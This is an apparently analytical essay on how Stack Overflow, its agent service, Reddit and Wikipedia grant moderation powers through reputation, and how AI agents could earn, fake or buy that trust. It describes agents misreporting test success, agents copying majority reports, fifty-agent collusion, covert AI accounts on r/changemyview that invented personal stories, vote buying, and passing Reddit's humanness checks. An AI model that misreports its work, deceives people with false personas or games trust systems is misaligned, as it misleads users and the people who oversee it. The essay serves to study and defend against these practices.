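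Better agents could make the trust problem worse even as they make the review queue easier to manage. de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that 80% of the pull requests he receives for his terminal software now involve AI. Early fixes were wrong or superficial, but over the past year they have mostly landed "in the right ballpark". That helps a maintainer with a long list of bugs. But bad code has been the most common way to spot an agent, and rejecting low-quality code won't stop an agent whose patches are as good as Tan's were.

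## Stack Overflow: points that unlock powers, for people and for agents

Maintainers decide whom to promote in an open-source project, and in the XZ case sockpuppets helped wear the maintainer down. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, members vote on one another's posts, and the votes turn into points. Members gain each power when they reach a set score, so they can't get promoted by pestering a volunteer.

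Jeff Atwood, who wrote the guide to Discourse's trust levels, co-founded Stack Overflow in 2008. By April 2023 it had more than 20 million registered users and 35 million answers. In June 2026, the company that runs it opened a separate service for AI agents. Agents there judge other agents' work from the start and earn their reputation by doing so, while people on Stack Overflow have to write posts that others like before they can do much to anyone else's.

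### What a score unlocks

An upvote on an answer adds 10 points to its author's score, as Jiang (2025) notes in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, an economic study of the site. Downvotes reduce the score, and members also lose points when the site cancels votes that one person cast for another in bulk. A commenter on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the rules of Stack Overflow and its sister sites, points out that members who fall back below a threshold through either kind of loss also lose the power it unlocked.

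The table shows the main steps on an established site, taken from a list that users compiled on Meta Stack Exchange. The middle column gives the number of upvotes on answers that a new member would need to reach each step, ignoring downvotes and other sources of points.

| Points | Upvotes needed | What the member can do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | Vote up, flag posts |
| 50 | 5 | Comment on anyone's post |
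| 125 | 13 | Vote down |
| 2,000 | 200 | Edit other people's posts without review |
| 3,000 | 300 | Vote to close and reopen questions |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | See deleted posts, vote to delete questions two days after closure |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | Vote to delete low-scoring answers, and low-scoring questions without the delay |

Stack Overflow (2025) gave the same two figures for voting in November 2025. The users' list is older and undated, so the company may have changed the higher thresholds since.

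Closing a question stops new answers and requires votes from several members. Closing, editing and deleting are all oversight powers, and few people hold any of them. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026), a study of the site's response to AI, found that 55% of active users had the 15 points needed to upvote, but only 9% had more than 1,000.

The threshold for a power depends on the site's stage as well as on how much trust the power requires. Voting to close requires 3,000 points on an established site in the network, 500 on a newer one still in public testing, and one on a site in private testing. Thresholds are lower on newer sites because somebody has to close bad questions before anybody has had time to earn many points. When a site moves to the next stage, members who fall short of the new thresholds lose their powers.

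The company also sells a private version to employers. Stack Overflow's *Reputation and voting*, a help page for that product, lists a requirement of 500 points for moderator tools on one plan, compared with 10,000 on the public site. A company's internal site has fewer voters, which makes points scarcer. An employer also knows who each member is and can discipline them, so it depends less on the score.

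A member who reaches 200 points on any site in the network gets a bonus of 100 points on the others. Someone who earned 200 points on the cooking site can therefore upvote and comment on programming questions from their first day on Stack Overflow.

### Good answers as a licence to judge

The score measures how much voters liked a member's posts, and the site uses it to decide who may judge other members' posts. Answering well and judging posts are related skills, since someone who has written hundreds of useful answers has probably read a lot of bad questions. But one clear answer to a common beginner's problem can collect 300 upvotes over the years, even if its author has never reviewed anything. The privileges also apply across the whole site, so a member who earned 3,000 points by explaining web-page layouts can vote to close a question about databases.

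Later platforms have tried to make the requirements for earning a power more relevant to that power. *If more users could vote, would they engage more?* (2023) gives the example of Codidact, a rival question-and-answer platform that grants voting based on the quality of a member's posts instead of a running total of points. This makes it harder to qualify by posting a lot, though members who write good posts may still be poor at judging other people's.

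Jiang tested the common claim that a site needs to offer such powers because they are what members work for. The field experiment covered 12,182 Stack Overflow users between August 2023 and January 2024. Jiang used personal accounts, with ethics approval and within the site's rules, to give each member of a randomly chosen group one anonymous upvote on a recent answer. The upvote raised the chance that its recipient would answer again by about 15%. The effect was slightly larger for those whom the extra points brought closer to their next privilege, but it also appeared among those who had just passed a threshold and had further to go.

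Jiang then fitted a model of why people contribute and simulated removing each motive. Removing privileges left the share of people willing to contribute at 84% of its normal level, while removing the social rewards of recognition cut it to 26%. If that is right, a site could detach its oversight powers from the score and keep most of its contributors. But the members in the experiment had typically written only four answers, so the result is weak evidence about people working towards 10,000 points.

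Jiang assigned the experiment's upvotes at random, so they didn't indicate which eligible answers were better, but each still added the same 10 points as a vote from someone whose problem the answer had solved. The upvotes also raised recipients' likelihood of casting at least one downvote in the next three weeks by about 20%.

### The ban on AI answers and the strike of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within days Stack Overflow's volunteers faced a flood of ChatGPT answers that read well but were often wrong. Moderators announced a temporary ban on them in early December. According to Scholtz and colleagues, the announcement gained a net 5,249 upvotes, the highest score that any post on the network's discussion site had received.

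The points system was part of the problem. Voters often judge an answer by reading it, without running the code. Writing a convincing answer used to take knowledge and time, but a language model could produce one in seconds. Anyone willing to paste its output could therefore collect points and gain powers over people who wrote their own answers.

The ban was hard to enforce because a short technical answer contains little that could prove who wrote it. Moderators had to rely on style, sudden bursts of posting and unreliable detection software. At the end of May 2023, the company told them to stop acting on most such evidence, arguing that moderators were suspending too many innocent people. Moderators replied that the new standard of proof left them almost unable to enforce the ban, and Scholtz and colleagues describe the decision as overturning the ban without consultation.

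Moderators went on strike from June to August. 125 of them signed a letter saying they would stop closing posts and handling flags, which are members' reports of bad posts. Question closures dipped during the strike, and a moderator's screenshot from that time showed a backlog of flags. The strikers went back after agreeing with the company on what evidence would justify removing a suspected AI answer.

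Both sides had a point. Newcomers have little reason to return if moderators suspend them for their writing style, and people who ignore a ban benefit when nobody is allowed to enforce it. The dispute also showed that the company had final authority over what members could do with their powers, even though members had earned those powers or been elected to them under public rules.

The ban on posting AI-generated answers outlasted the strike. As of June 2026, the main site's terms of service also barred AI agents from using it, according to *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, a blog post by a developer who works with coding agents daily. An operator therefore cannot earn points there through an agent without breaking the rules. An operator whose agent posts correct answers can probably earn points undetected more easily than in 2022, when bad answers gave many of these accounts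 away.

### Fewer questions and freer votes

At its peak in 2014, Stack Overflow received more than 200,000 new questions a month. In December 2025 it received 3,862, about as many as it had received each day in April 2023, when the decline was already well under way. Burtch and colleagues, whose research Jiang summarises, found that the release of ChatGPT reduced questions most in subjects on which the model had plenty of public training data. The decline began years before that release, so competition from AI cannot explain all of it.

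A site that is short of people has less reason to make newcomers wait for privileges. In November 2025, the company extended "free votes" to all users. These are separate from ordinary votes, which still have thresholds of 15 and 125 points. The company says that letting newcomers take part early is among the most effective ways to bring them back. It had also made commenting easier. Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) says that reputation gates were once a practical defence against spam and bad actors, but now "work against our effort to create a more open and inclusive platform". The company planned for automated tools to catch more of the spam.

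This was a big change from 2010, when Stack Overflow's *Membership has its privileges* compared newly earned powers to superpowers that arrived overnight without instructions, and introduced a page showing members their progress towards each one. Jiang's results lend the new policy some indirect support. In another simulation, an extra upvote for every high-quality answer increased contributions by 25%. But that result concerns people who receive votes, and the company mainly hoped to win over people who cast them. The 2023 essay on wider voting, written about an earlier trial, predicted only a small effect in either direction.

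The company's argument treats the gates mainly as a defence against spam, which software can often recognise from the text. The gates also protected the votes that give members all their later powers. A vote for an accomplice looks like any other vote. If votes from new accounts add to an author's points, a handful of those accounts could lift another past the first thresholds without anyone writing anything useful. If the votes change only a post's displayed score, they can distort only what readers see.

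The fall in activity makes manipulation easier. At the peak, more than 6,500 questions arrived each day, and a small group of colluding accounts could have voted on very few of them. At the December 2025 rate of about 125 questions a day, five accounts casting 25 votes each per day could vote on every one. Honest newcomers have fewer questions to answer and fewer readers to vote for them. Scores do not expire, so people who earned powers when the site was busy keep them. This makes an old account with a high score harder to replace and more attractive to buy.

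Stack Overflow has also narrowed one of those powers, the vote to close questions. The site used to close questions that asked for opinions or had no single right answer, but it opened such questions to all users on 19 February 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). Members with 3,000 points can still vote to close questions, but they have lost one of the usual reasons for doing so.

### Agents that check one another's fixes

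On 10 June 2026, the company launched Stack Overflow for Agents as a beta. It addresses the problem of coding agents repeating each other's work. An agent may spend twenty minutes working around a change in a software library, then lose what it learned when the session ends, while another agent works through the same change. Mozilla has a similar open-source project called cq, according to InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own*.

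In the cycle Stack Overflow describes, an agent with a problem first searches the existing posts. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. A post may be an unsolved question, a "TIL" (today I learned) that records how the agent found and fixed a fault, or a "Blueprint" that describes a reusable design. Other agents that try the advice then report what happened. The launch blog post lists three possible reports: the advice worked as written, worked with changes, or did not work. These reports count for more than votes in deciding which posts to trust. An agent earns reputation by submitting them and earns none for posting alone.

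Rewarding agents for checks instead of posts is sensible because they can produce text so easily that a site rewarding posts would soon be flooded with them. But a report that a fix worked or failed helps decide what other agents will rely on, so filing one is an oversight power. The new site has newcomers start by judging others' work, while the old one required members to earn points before casting even an ordinary vote.

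InfoQ reports that a human must review and approve posts before publication, and the company also says people approve what gets published. But the mechanism the company describes is a file of instructions telling the agent to show its draft to its owner first. This is weaker than required approval because the agent may not follow the instructions, and an owner who wants many posts quickly can tell it to skip that step.

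Existing members reacted with hostility. The announcement on the site's discussion forum stood at −48 votes when the blog post appeared, and all twelve replies were critical. In the most popular reply, a member asked how the company would make money from it. Others objected that the new content did not carry the open licence that covers the old site, or pointed out that it was awkward to invite agents while the terms of service banned them.

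Usage seems to have grown, but it is unclear by how much. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) says that by October owners were creating agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin. It gives no starting number, so the total may still be small. PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, a podcast from 2 December, discusses why agents use TILs and Blueprints more than questions and answers. No figures for active agents, false reports or suspended owners had appeared by then, so although the weaknesses below follow from the design, nobody has shown how often they cause trouble.

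### When a report of success is wrong

The preference for TILs affects how posts get checked. On the old site, the person who asked a question had the problem at hand and could try the answer. A TIL usually has no asker, so no one else tests it until another agent runs into the same problem.

That agent may be wrong about the result, because agents sometimes report success after a failure. The blog post calls their reports an imperfect signal, less reliable than the automated tests that AI companies can observe in their own products. As an invented example, suppose an agent reports success for 95% of fixes that work and 20% of those that don't. If a fix has a 50% chance of working, one report of success raises that to 83%, and five independent reports raise it to 99.96%. But if five agents run on the same model and misread the same output in the same way, the probability stays near 83%, even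 though the post with the fix would display five confirmations.

An honest report can also support a harmful fix. Suppose a program cannot connect to a server because of a faulty security certificate, and a post advises switching off certificate checks. Every agent that tries this can truthfully report that the advice worked as written, but each has left its owner's program open to interception. The same would hold for a post that recommends a useful package with a backdoor inside, such as the backdoored versions of XZ Utils, which still compressed files correctly.

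People have copied bad advice from Stack Overflow for years, but an agent can apply it before any person has read it. The company warns that one bad Blueprint could mislead every agent building the kind of system it describes. A single false confirmation that gets a popular post favoured could therefore do more damage than a careless upvote used to.

Stack Overflow's private product adds a human check. It gives each piece of internal knowledge a trust score based on its source, age, supporting evidence, the expertise behind it and whether a person has confirmed it, as 商傳媒's *Stack Overflow強化平台 助AI代理判讀企業知識可信度* (2026) reports. When an agent needs confirmation, the software finds a suitable expert and messages them through their company's chat system. Employees can confirm information as part of their jobs, but a public service would need volunteers, and many potential volunteers had just voted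 against the idea.

### One owner with fifty agents

The case for pooling agents' experience depends on the agents being separate observers. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, argues that no single agent can establish whether a shared tool or data source is trustworthy, and that many independent agents have to corroborate it. Chard's system, Cairn, collects ratings with supporting evidence, gives old ratings less weight, and treats scores based on few ratings with caution. Chard tested Cairn in simulations of lying, collusion and camouflage.

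Caution about small numbers is easy to build in. A common formula estimates the chance that a fix works as

(reports of success + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2).

One success gives an estimate of 67% instead of 100%, and the estimate moves closer to the raw share as reports accumulate. Suppose three owners with one agent each report that a fix failed, while a fourth owner has 50 agents report that it worked. Counting every agent gives 51 ÷ 55, or 93%. Counting each owner once gives 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The formula is sound in both cases, but counting every agent treats one owner's reports as if they came from 50 people.

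Stack Overflow for Agents requires a person to claim each agent through a Stack Overflow account, so it could count reports by owner. That would stop a lazy attacker, but a determined one would be pushed towards buying accounts. Even if each new account needed a text-message check, fifty accounts would cost $13 at the average American price in the University of Cambridge's index. Giving new owners' reports little weight at first would add only one waiting period, because all fifty accounts could wait at the same time.

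Rewarding verification also encourages agents to make up reports, because that is easier than running the test. If the service judges accuracy by agreement with the majority, an agent can earn the reward by copying the majority. Once a post has nine confirmations, a tenth agent gains nothing by running the fix, and if it does run the fix and finds a real fault, it looks unreliable. Requiring test output would make reports harder to fake, although agents can fake the output too. The service could check more reliably by running a random sample of fixes itself and comparing the results with the agents' reports.

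### What the owner's score adds

An agent's profile shows who registered it and that person's score. Stack Overflow calls this a "community trust anchor" and says it ties the agent's accuracy and contributions to its owner's "established human reputation". In the launch announcement's example, the agent JonnyFive belongs to the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, whose score appears as 101. That score is too low to cast an ordinary downvote on the main site. A new account would show the same score after receiving the 100-point bonus from elsewhere in the network.

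The link between an agent and its owner gives the service someone to contact, and to suspend if the agent misbehaves. This makes the owner accountable as long as they can't easily come back under another name. The link also encourages readers to trust an agent because its owner has a high score, but points from answers written in 2012 are very little evidence of whether a model released last month reports its test results honestly.

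Penalties also deter some owners more than others. An owner with 20,000 points could lose powers that took about 2,000 upvotes to earn, and so has good reason to supervise an agent carefully, while the owner of a week-old account has almost nothing to lose. Harsh penalties would mainly scare off experienced members, who can't watch every command an agent runs, and leave the service to people with disposable accounts. It would make more sense to forgive isolated mistakes and act on patterns, such as repeated confirmations of fixes that failed everywhere else.

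Letting credit flow from agents to their owners would be more dangerous. If an agent's confirmations raised its owner's score on the main site, an operator could use a few hundred agents to earn votes to close and delete what people write there, even though the site's terms bar agents. The company can avoid this by lowering an owner's standing on the main site when their agent commits abuse, without raising it when the agent succeeds. An owner who had lent out an account, or lost control of it as Giovannini claimed to have done in Fedora, could then still lose powers, but no agent could have added to them.

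## Reddit: covert AI accounts, bought votes and AI moderators

Stack Overflow ties each power to a number of points. Reddit also gives every member a public score, but power over other people's posts doesn't come from that score. Volunteers run the site's communities, called subreddits, under rules they write themselves. Reddit has more than 100,000 subreddits and over 130 million daily visitors, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

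### What karma unlocks

A Reddit account's score, called *karma*, rises when other users upvote its posts and comments and falls when they downvote them. Many communities set minimums for karma and account age, and software removes posts from accounts that fall short. These minimums hinder spammers and people who open new accounts to get around bans. They also affect ordinary newcomers, who may not know that a minimum exists until their post is removed. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Reddit describing the thresholds as "invisible barriers".

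Karma is a rough measure of quality. Gilbert, who moderates the history forum AskHistorians, writes that Reddit's voting rewards early answers over good ones, because earlier answers collect more votes and Reddit then shows them to more people. AskHistorians removes short answers and jokes to leave room for experts, who need time to write. An agent can answer every new question within a minute, so on a less strict forum it would have a head start in collecting votes.

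Reddit's moderators can delete other members' comments, but no amount of karma gives a member that power. In a 2023 filing in California, Reddit described moderators as the users who "create and maintain" communities. A community's founder moderates it, and moderators invite others to join them. They may look at a candidate's history, as open-source maintainers do, but no score entitles anyone to an invitation.

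Reddit can also remove moderators. *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* describes a limit that began in December 2025. People who moderated five or more communities with at least 100,000 visitors every 28 days could no longer accept invitations to moderate others of that size. Moderators over the limit had until 31 March 2026 to comply, after which Reddit would start removing them from some of their communities.

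### AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" (∆) to comments that shift their view. In April 2025, the moderators told the community's 3.8 million users that University of Zurich researchers had been running an experiment there for months without permission, using AI accounts to argue with members (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

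*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft paper, reports that their covert AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. A researcher read every comment before it was posted. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment and compared the results with those of human commenters.

| Who or what wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
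|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI that also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| People | 3% | 2–3% |

According to the draft, the tailored comments did better than 99% of the community's regular commenters. Another AI model had made guesses about the poster from the person's posting history, but these guesses made no measurable difference.

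The comparison with people is less secure than the table suggests. The researchers dropped every post that later disappeared, which left 478 of the 1,061. People who delete their posts may be harder or easier to persuade. But The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Over all 1,061 posts, that is about 13 deltas per 100 posts, more than four times the human rate per comment, so the missing posts probably don't explain the gap.

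Lying might explain why the AI accounts were persuasive. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The software developer Willison (2025) pointed out that debaters who are free to invent personal experiences could do better than debaters who stick to the truth, whether a person or a machine does the writing. The researchers had no comparison group of people who were free to lie, so they can't separate the effect of lying from the effect of using AI.

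### Why the paper never came out

The accounts broke the community's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The researchers admitted this and apologised, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators objected that the researchers had not asked them and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. The moderators had, however, helped more than a dozen academic teams, and they had no complaint about OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum.

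Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there was "no question" that it was unethical. Gilbert also asked whether members would keep trusting that they were talking to people, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Such a loss of trust would harm everyone who argues there in good faith, including people who never encountered one of the accounts.

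404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, but its advice was not binding.

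After the moderators complained, the university told them it had formally warned the lead researcher. It declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced it was preparing legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, so the figures in the table come from an abandoned draft.

### Ten thousand karma and no request for power

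The accounts collected more than 10,000 comment karma, and the draft reports that no user suggested that AI had written the comments. However, Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* says the researchers created 34 accounts and that Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* says the researchers disclosed 13 accounts, which matches the number that remained.

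If those 13 accounts earned all the karma, they averaged about 770 each, so a community that required a few hundred points from newcomers would have let a typical one in. The filters meant the researchers had to open 2.6 accounts for each one that survived, but that extra work matters little if software does it.

The deltas are hard to classify. They differ from false reputation because members awarded them honestly, but members were partly judging personal stories from people who did not exist. Members couldn't have used an account's high score to detect the deception, because the invented stories had helped earn that score.

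No account asked to become a moderator, so the experiment didn't test whether one would have succeeded. Moderators choose their colleagues, and an account that argues well with strangers has not shown that it can settle disputes or work with a team. Jia Tan became an XZ maintainer by helping one overworked volunteer for months, which none of the Zurich accounts tried to do. A researcher also checked every comment, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that post without supervision. But an operator repeating it today would have much better models than those from 2024.

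### The market in votes and old accounts

People can also try to buy influence on Reddit, and chatbots are a new reason to do so. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that brands plant disguised advertising on Reddit so that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention them. The makers of both chatbots pay to use Reddit's forums, which are among the sources chatbots cite most. A vote on Reddit therefore affects what people read elsewhere.

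Reliable evidence about the trade is scarce. The best figures come from Reddit's investigation of a government campaign that may not have bought anything. In 2018, Reddit banned 944 accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) recounts that only 282 of them (about 30%) had any karma, and that routine moderation had already removed 145 of those before the investigation began. These figures leave out any accounts that Reddit never identified.

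The year before, the Forbes journalist Jay McGregor had paid an agency $200 to push a fake story up the site. Sellers now advertise much lower prices. On 2 November 2026, Novaknown found upvotes on offer at two cents each. At that price, lifting a post to where chatbots tend to quote it would cost about 40 cents. These prices come from advertisements by people who sell deception, and the advertisements don't show how many of the votes arrive or how long they last before Reddit removes them.

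The price lists are more useful for comparing products. One seller asked 9 cents for a new account and 56 cents for one registered in 2022. If buyers pay close to these prices, an account four years older costs them less than 50 cents extra. A minimum account age would then inconvenience a real newcomer far more than a buyer.

Bought votes can push down a rival's post as well as lift the buyer's own, though they don't make anyone a moderator. One seller offers downvotes for use against rivals, at half the price of upvotes. Stack Overflow members have to earn the right to downvote, but any Reddit account can vote, so buyers on Reddit can get this small share of oversight power without earning reputation.

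### Asking whether a person is there

On 25 March 2026, Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to prove that a person was behind them. Signs of automation, such as posting faster than a person could, trigger the request. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit expected the requests to be rare and might restrict accounts that failed. The first methods were Face ID and passkeys, login keys stored on a device that the owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit was also considering outside services, including World ID, which uses biometrics to prove that someone is human. Reddit regards government ID as a last resort for countries that require it.

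Reddit wants to confirm that a person exists without learning who it is, which matters because users discuss their illnesses and marriages under pseudonyms. This limits what the check can prove. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes the company's admission that a passkey gives "no proof of individuality" and shows only that "a human probably did something". Someone with fifty accounts could pass the check on every one. Preventing that would take something like the personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues proposed.

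The check is aimed at accounts that nobody is watching, and only accounts that look suspicious face it. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed it because each had a researcher behind it. That seems right, and the same goes for anyone who lets an agent write but presses the button personally. Reddit allows people to post AI-written text, although individual communities may forbid it.

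Since 31 March 2026, Reddit has labelled the profiles of permitted bots that it has identified or that their developers have registered. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit also encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use. This is a sensible defence against bots using reputation that a person earned, but it depends on honest registration, and an operator who wants an agent to pass as a person won't register it. Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but that figure doesn't show how many it misses.

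Communities that ban AI-written text have to detect it themselves, and they make mistakes. Gilbert writes that AskHistorians has banned real people after mistaking them for bots. Members also accuse one another, and one of the accused was a famous historian who had taken part for years. The accused are often people with disabilities or people still learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries. AskHistorians removes public accusations and lets people appeal, but Gilbert has seen members withdraw from the community after being wrongly flagged.

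### Rules Hub: an AI that moderators appoint

In August 2026, Reddit expanded Rules Hub, a tool that gives AI an oversight power without requiring it to have karma. The tool uses language models to judge whether a post or comment breaks the "intent" of a community's rules. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, explains that moderators write the rules and choose whether the tool sends a violation to them for review, filters it, or removes it without waiting for a person. They can test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and read explanations of the system's actions in its logs.

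Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities over several months, then opened it to all new communities. It planned a wider release later in 2026 but acknowledged that the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in large or complicated communities.

Automated systems already handled 68.6% of the more than 81 million post and comment removals by moderators in one reporting period, according to Reddit. The best known of these systems, Automod, looks for words and patterns that moderators specify. The moderator and researcher Shagun Jhaver and three colleagues found that people still had to correct its mistakes (MIT Technology Review, 2019). When Automod removes a harmless post, a moderator can look up the word responsible and delete it from the list. Correcting an AI model that misinterprets the intent of a rule is less predictable, because the moderator has to reword the rule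 and hope that the new wording works better.

Neither Horne nor The Next Web reports an error rate for Rules Hub, and even a low one could be misleading. Suppose a community gets 2,000 comments a day, 100 of which break a rule, and the model judges 95% of each kind correctly. It would remove 95 of the comments that break a rule and 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones, so half of the comments it removed would be harmless. Something similar happens whenever most comments are fine.

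The choice between flagging and automatic removal therefore matters. With flagging, moderators in the example would read 190 comments instead of 2,000 and could keep the 95 harmless ones, though they might not catch every mistake. The Next Web cites Wharton researchers who found that people accept AI outputs 80% of the time, and at that rate moderators would remove 76 harmless comments. Even so, a person could answer for each decision, whereas automatic removal relies on the commenter to notice the mistake and complain.

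Horne and The Next Web don't describe a separate appeal process for Rules Hub. Reddit users ordinarily appeal by writing to the community's moderators, who can restore the post. They first have to know that it was removed, and Reddit itself lists "unclear removals" among the obstacles newcomers face. A moderator who reads the complaint would at least have the logs. Appeals would be much easier to write if users knew which rule the model applied and whether a person had reviewed the removal.

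One moderator quoted in Scott's *Reddit mods* complained that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules, and called Automod "load bearing". A Reddit vice-president conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod, but the company still intends to move enforcement to the new tool. It has promised to test replacements with moderators before changing existing arrangements.

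The company also hopes that better detection will let communities rely less on karma and account age. That would help honest newcomers, and if old accounts cost 56 cents, communities would lose little protection against people who buy them. Scott objects that karma and age thresholds also stop banned members who come back under a new name, and that Reddit is relying on AI to tell them apart from newcomers. Rules Hub checks the content of posts, so it would miss a returning troll who behaves for a month or an advertiser whose fake recommendation breaks no written rule.

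Appointing an AI moderator offers more control and accountability than letting an agent earn power. An agent that farms karma chooses when to seek influence, and its operator may be unknown. With Rules Hub, by contrast, moderators decide when to use it and which rules it may enforce, Reddit is publicly responsible for the software, and a community that dislikes the results can return to Automod. That fallback will weaken if Reddit retires Automod's enforcement tools as planned. The Next Web reports that Reddit is also moving outside apps and trusted automation onto its own developer platform, so moderators who wanted to replace Rules Hub would have to build the alternative there.

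## Wikipedia: automatic rights, elected administrators and approved bots

Reddit's moderators can give an AI tool a limited job and later revoke it. English Wikipedia has let programs edit on similar terms for many years. It also has two other ways of granting privileges, both meant for people. Software grants some rights automatically once an account has made enough edits, and editors choose administrators after a public discussion. In October 2021, a banned editor's sockpuppet nearly became an administrator. In March 2026, an operator did not apply for permission before letting an AI agent write articles, and a volunteer blocked the agent.

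### Edit counts, public votes and bot approval

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but volunteers protect some of them from new accounts. An account that is more than four days old and has made ten edits becomes *autoconfirmed* and can edit lightly protected pages, according to *Transwiki importers*, a Wikipedia help page. After 30 days and 500 edits, it becomes *extended confirmed* and can edit more heavily protected pages.

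Only extended-confirmed accounts may edit articles on a few bitterly disputed subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that handles the site's hardest disputes, set out this rule in *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard/Archive 13* (2020–2022). Newer accounts may suggest changes on an article's talk page, where editors discuss it, but may not join internal discussions, such as whether to delete an article. Editors in those subjects therefore gain a say over other people's work when they reach 500 edits.

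The software counts edits regardless of quality, so 500 corrected commas qualify an account as well as 500 researched paragraphs. An agent could correct the commas in a day and wait out the rest of the month. *Extended confirmed definition* (2025), a proposal put to the site's editors in May 2025, would have raised the wait to 90 days, but Wikipedia's rough guide to extended confirmed protection still listed 30 days in March 2026. The longer wait would have delayed an operator starting from nothing by two months, but it would not have delayed one who already had a stock of old accounts.

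Administrators can delete pages, read deleted ones and block accounts. Editors vet candidates through "requests for adminship". In 2021, editors were conducting the first full review of this process since 2015 (Mikehawk10, *Editors discuss Wikipedia's vetting process for administrators*, 2021). Each editor may ask the candidate two questions, then support, oppose or stay neutral, usually with a reason. The public vote was still in use in 2025, when the candidate in *Requests for adminship/Giraffer* (2025) won by 221 to 0.

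Bots take the third route, approval. Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot to be harmless and useful, have approval, use a separate account and have a responsible operator. The operator asks the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers who know the policy well, to approve a particular task, and the group usually asks for a short trial first. A Wikipedia glossary adds that a bot's account should clearly show who runs it. *The Roles Bots Play in Wikipedia* (2019) sorted 1,601 bots into nine roles by what they did. Some of them undo likely vandalism, so Wikipedia has long given programs a narrow oversight power.

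| Right | Condition | What the condition tests | Who can withdraw the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | More than 4 days, 10 edits | A little activity | Administrators, by blocking the account |
| Extended confirmed | 30 days, 500 edits | More activity, without a block | Administrators |
| Administrator | Broad support in a public discussion | Past conduct and judgement, as other editors see them | The Arbitration Committee |
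| Bot | Approval of a specific task | Whether the program does that task properly | The Bot Approvals Group, or an administrator who blocks the account |

The committee can act quickly when necessary. On 20 November 2021, three arbitrators temporarily removed an administrator's rights because they suspected someone else had taken over the account.

### The Eostrix candidacy

The Signpost (2019), the volunteers' newspaper, reported that an editor called Icewhiz was banned indefinitely on 1 October 2019 for harassing people outside the site. An account called Eostrix appeared the same month and made about 22,000 edits over the next two years, many of them while checking new articles and reporting improper usernames.

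Early in 2021, Eostrix asked an experienced editor, HJ Mitchell, for a nomination. Mitchell suggested getting more experience first, especially with articles. Eostrix came back with several, including one on a jade mine disaster in Myanmar that had passed a quality review. Mitchell posted the nomination on 14 October, and another editor, Girth Summit, added a second. Eostrix accepted on 17 October in a statement that included the sentence "I have not registered any additional accounts on Wikipedia."

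Voting began within the hour. At 01:00 UTC on 20 October, the Arbitration Committee announced that it had blocked Eostrix as a sockpuppet of Icewhiz. *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021), the record of the candidacy, shows that the vote closed a minute later with 123 in favour, one against and two neutral. The last supporter had voted 14 minutes before the announcement.

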